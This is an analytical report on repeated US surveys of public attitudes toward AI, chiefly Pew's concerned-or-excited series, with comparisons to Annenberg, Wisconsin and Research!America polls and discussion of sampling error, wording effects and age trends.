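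The part about awareness became outdated fastest. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of adults had heard of it, a higher share than had heard of AI weather prediction. The parts about optimism and management are based mainly on the surveys from 2018 and 2019. The optimism looks stronger than it was because NCSES left out the people who opposed AI or thought it was bad for society.

NCSES had a more direct measure available. In its *concerned-or-excited question*, Pew asks people whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew first used the question in 2021 and found more concern than excitement, a result it mentions on the page about ChatGPT that NCSES cites. Pew repeated the question in the December 2022 survey (TechNewsLit 2023) and published the results in February 2023 in *Public Awareness of Artificial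 Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks 2023). NCSES used that survey for weather, skin cancer and news writing, but its AI section does not include the concerned-or-excited result.

The lag in survey research does not explain this omission. Little good data on chatbots existed in early 2023, but the concerned-or-excited question covers AI in general, and Pew had published two rounds of results about a year or more before the 2024 report came out. NCSES may have preferred findings about particular technologies. Even so, readers of the 2024 section would learn that people felt "conditional optimism" but not that more were concerned than excited when Pew asked them to weigh the two.

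## Polls that repeat the same AI question

Pew has asked its American Trends Panel the concerned-or-excited question six times since 2021. These surveys provide the kind of trend data for AI that the Indicators have long had for science in general. A few other organisations have also repeated an AI question, but their wording differs from Pew's, and some of the differences greatly affect the results.

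### The concerned-or-excited series

Pew Research Center asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel overall. It varies the order of the "more excited" and "more concerned" answers and always puts "equally" last. The table gives the full series in percent, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195*.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
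|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all the change came in the eight months between the second and third surveys. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, while the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 and the share who were more excited fell by 5. The equally concerned and excited group accounted for more of the net change than the more excited group.

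The 2021 question differed slightly in that it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a definition. In the next two surveys, the definition and an item on how much people had heard about AI came just before the question, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). The large rise therefore occurred between two surveys with the same wording and lead-in.

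### The panel behind the series

Pew has recruited panel members by mail since 2018. It draws a random sample of home addresses from a US Postal Service list and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to take a survey. At the end, it invites that person to join the panel, which does not accept volunteers. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, the panel has roughly 10,000 members, and Pew adds new people every year.

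Few of the people Pew first approaches answer a given survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the rate at each stage for June 2026: 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join agreed, 40% of those were still active, and 86% of the active members in the sample took part. Multiplying the four rates gives about 3%. A low rate does not by itself bias the results, but it would if people willing to take surveys viewed AI differently from people who are not. Pew weights the answers by education, party, internet use and other characteristics, which removes only the bias that those characteristics account for.

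Gramlich (2024) explains in *Q&A* that Pew added telephone interviews to the online panel in mid-2024 because handing out tablets had not reached offline Americans as well as Pew had hoped. A new survey company took over the fieldwork that year.

Adding phone interviews is unlikely to have affected the trend much. In June 2026, only 126 of the 3,488 respondents answered by phone. If they had been 20 points more concerned than everyone else, the total would have risen by about 0.7 points before weighting. The jump in concern also came while the panel was still entirely online.

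### Which changes are larger than chance

When two surveys use separate samples with margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the change between them is

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²).

The December 2022 survey had a margin of error of 1.4 points (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks 2023, *Methodology*). Pew interviewed slightly more people in 2023, so that survey's margin should be about the same. The margin of error for the change is then √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points. The 14-point rise is seven times as large, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for it.

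The margin of error for June 2026 is 1.8 points. If the 2025 margin was 1.6 points, as in August 2024, the margin for the change is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points. The rise from 50% to 52% is smaller than that, and rounding adds uncertainty because the unrounded difference could be anywhere from one point to three.

Both calculations slightly overstate the margin of error for a change, because some panel members answer more than one survey and tend to give similar answers each time. Correcting for this would strengthen the first result. The second would be close to the margin but still not good evidence of a rise.

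### What caused the jump

The two surveys can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious candidate for explaining the change. ChatGPT became widely known between them, but news coverage of AI, warnings about AI and rival products arrived in the same period. The series has only one reading before these developments and one after, with no comparison group of Americans who missed the news. The question also doesn't cover people's reasons for their answers.

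Pew's data cast doubt on the idea that concern rose only because more people had heard of AI. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26% to 33%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern also rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. In both surveys, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little, so a shift from "a little" to "a lot" would by itself have lowered overall concern. The groups did not contain the same people in both surveys, so this evidence is suggestive rather than decisive.

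### Young adults catch up

The total has been flat since 2023, but the results within age groups have changed. The next table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
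| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

McClain and Park emphasise the rise in concern among adults under 30, a majority of whom are more concerned than excited for the first time. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 gets less attention, but at 12 points since 2023 it is nearly as large as the 13-point rise among the youngest. The two changes largely cancel out in the total.

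The margin of error is larger for a single age group than for the whole sample. A group that made up a quarter of the sample would have about twice the overall margin, and its change from 2023 to 2026 would have a margin of roughly 4.6 points. The youngest group is probably smaller than a quarter, which would make its margin larger, but both changes are well over 4.6 points.

Views on job losses have also changed while answers to the general question held steady. In 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by June 2026, 71% did. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Pew's three-answer question can miss this kind of change because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2024 cannot report greater concern.

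### Expectations for the next 10 or 20 years

For a study published in 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed the public and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024, asking both groups many of the same questions. The percentages below come from Pew's *Topline*, and some are sums of rounded figures.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years: positive | 16 | 56 |
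| Equally positive and negative | 33 | 23 |
| Negative | 34 | 15 |
| Not sure | 16 | 6 |
| More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 38 |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| AI more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24 | 76 |

Pew did not weight the expert data, so the results describe the experts who answered rather than the whole profession. The lack of weighting is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. The experts were still pessimistic about elections, with about six in ten expecting AI to have a negative effect, compared with half of the public.

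The same share of experts and the public, 38%, chose "equally concerned and excited", which suggests that people don't choose it only because they know too little to decide.

Pew asked about expectations again in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative effect, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% were not sure. The 16% figure is widely repeated, but fewer than half of the other 84% expected a negative effect.

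The positive share in 2026 was the same as in 2024, and the negative share was about six points higher. But the 2024 question asked about "the U.S." and the 2026 question asked about "society", so the change in wording might explain the difference.

A poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center makes that less likely. Annenberg asked a probability sample of 1,330 adults about AI's effect on "the U.S." over the next 10 years. Its fieldwork began on the same day as Pew's, February 17, and ran until March 20. Annenberg's *Topline Report* (2026) shows that 17% expected a positive effect, 42% a negative one and 32% an equal mix, all within two points of Pew's results. Whether a poll asks about "the U.S." or "society", and about 10 or 20 years, seems to matter little, unless the two differences cancelled out. Americans therefore probably did become more pessimistic between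 2024 and early 2026.

Annenberg repeated the question in June and July 2026 with 1,320 people, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the first round. The negative share went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change of −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4). Annenberg also compared each returning person's two answers and found a change of −1.4 points, with a narrower interval of −5.1 to +2.3. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows a change.

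Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. As with Pew's question on jobs, opinion on a concrete issue changed while the general outlook did not.

### Risk and benefit on separate scales

Pew and Annenberg ask people to weigh good against bad in one answer. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked separately how risky and how beneficial AI will be. They have published versions of *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, 2022 and 2026, using only two surveys. The 2022 version is an update based on the same YouGov interviews from early 2020 as the original. The 2026 version uses an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults from the Bovitz-Forthright web panel.

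Each scale has five points, with "somewhat" in the middle. The table shows the percentage who chose one of the top two.

| For whom | Risky, 2020 | Risky, 2025 | Beneficial, 2020 | Beneficial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Democratic society" (2020), "society" (2025) | 33 | 49 | 19 | 26 |
| "Most Americans" (2020), "the average American" (2025) | 29 | 35 | 20 | 23 |
| "You personally" (both years) | 23 | 24 | 18 | 25 |

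Perceived risk and perceived benefit both rose, and a single scale could not show both increases. The largest increase, in risk to society, is the hardest to interpret because the researchers dropped the word "democratic" from the wording. In the only row with unchanged wording, perceived risk hardly changed and perceived benefit rose by seven points. Even that row is not an exact comparison, because the definition of AI and the panel company also changed.

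Half of the people surveyed in 2025 chose the middle answer, that AI is "somewhat beneficial" for society, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether they are counted. Only 26% see substantial benefit, but 75% see at least some benefit when this group is included. "Somewhat beneficial" is mildly favourable, unlike Pew's "equally", so the two middle answers should not be treated as equivalent.

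### Potential or risk

Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between a statement that AI has "tremendous potential to bring about advancements that will improve my life" and one that it "presents significant risks to my quality of life" through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. People can also say they are not sure, but there is no middle option.

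In August 2020, just over half of 1,025 adults chose potential over risk when asked about AI, according to Research!America's *Public Opinion on Science and STEM Topics*. In January 2026, 43% of 1,007 adults chose potential, 49% chose risk and 9% were unsure, according to Research!America's *January National Survey* (2026). The share choosing risk rose about 16 points, from about 33% in 2020. The wording differed only in that the 2020 statement said "technology advancements".

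Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) attributes the trend to people learning more about AI. The question does not measure knowledge of AI, so this explanation is a guess. A person can also easily believe both statements.

### Why the polls disagree

The latest results range from a near tie to a margin of more than five to one.

| Poll | What people judge | Middle option | Sample | Unfavourable | Favourable |
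|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | Equally both (37%) | Probability | 52% | 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect on society, 20 years | Equally both (31%) | Probability | 40% | 16% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US, 10 years | Equal (35%) | Probability | 39% | 18% |
| Wisconsin, October 2025 | Risk and benefit to society, asked separately | "Somewhat" (37% and 50%) | Web panel | 49% | 26% |
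| Research!America, January 2026 | Potential or risk for one's own life | None | Online | 49% | 43% |

Research!America offered no middle option, which explains part of the gap between its result and Pew's. If everyone in Pew's "equally" group in June 2026 had chosen excitement instead, the result would have been 52% to 46%, close to Research!America's 49% to 43%. But if they had split evenly, concern would still have led by more than 40 points.

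Another part of the explanation is that Research!America asks about people's own lives, and people seem to expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, negative expectations exceeded positive ones by 24 points for society but by only 8 points (31% to 23%) for the person answering. The Wisconsin survey also found risk well ahead of benefit for society, but the two almost level for "you personally".

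Pew's phrase "daily life" could refer to either. The phrase may also affect age groups differently. People aged 65 and over are the most concerned group on Pew's question, yet in Annenberg's summer survey only 30% of them expected AI to harm the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Older people may dislike meeting AI in shops and on the phone without expecting it to harm the country. The answer choices may instead explain the difference, since Annenberg accepts "not sure", which 12% of the oldest group chose, while Pew's question offers no such answer. None of these polls varied the phrase at random, so the size of its effect is unknown.

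The effect of sample type is harder to assess because the polls with weaker samples also asked different questions. The polls' published margins of error are also not comparable. Research!America gives a "theoretical" margin of 3.1 points for 1,007 people, which is the standard figure for a simple random sample. Annenberg interviewed more people but reports a wider margin, 3.5 points, because it allows for weighting.

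The age gap in Research!America's January 2026 results looks particularly doubtful, with 60% of people aged 18 to 24 choosing risk but only 37% of those aged 25 to 34. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 and 53% of those aged 26 to 35 saw AI as a substantial risk to society. A sharp divide at 25 is more likely to come from small subsamples or careless answers than from a real difference between the two groups.
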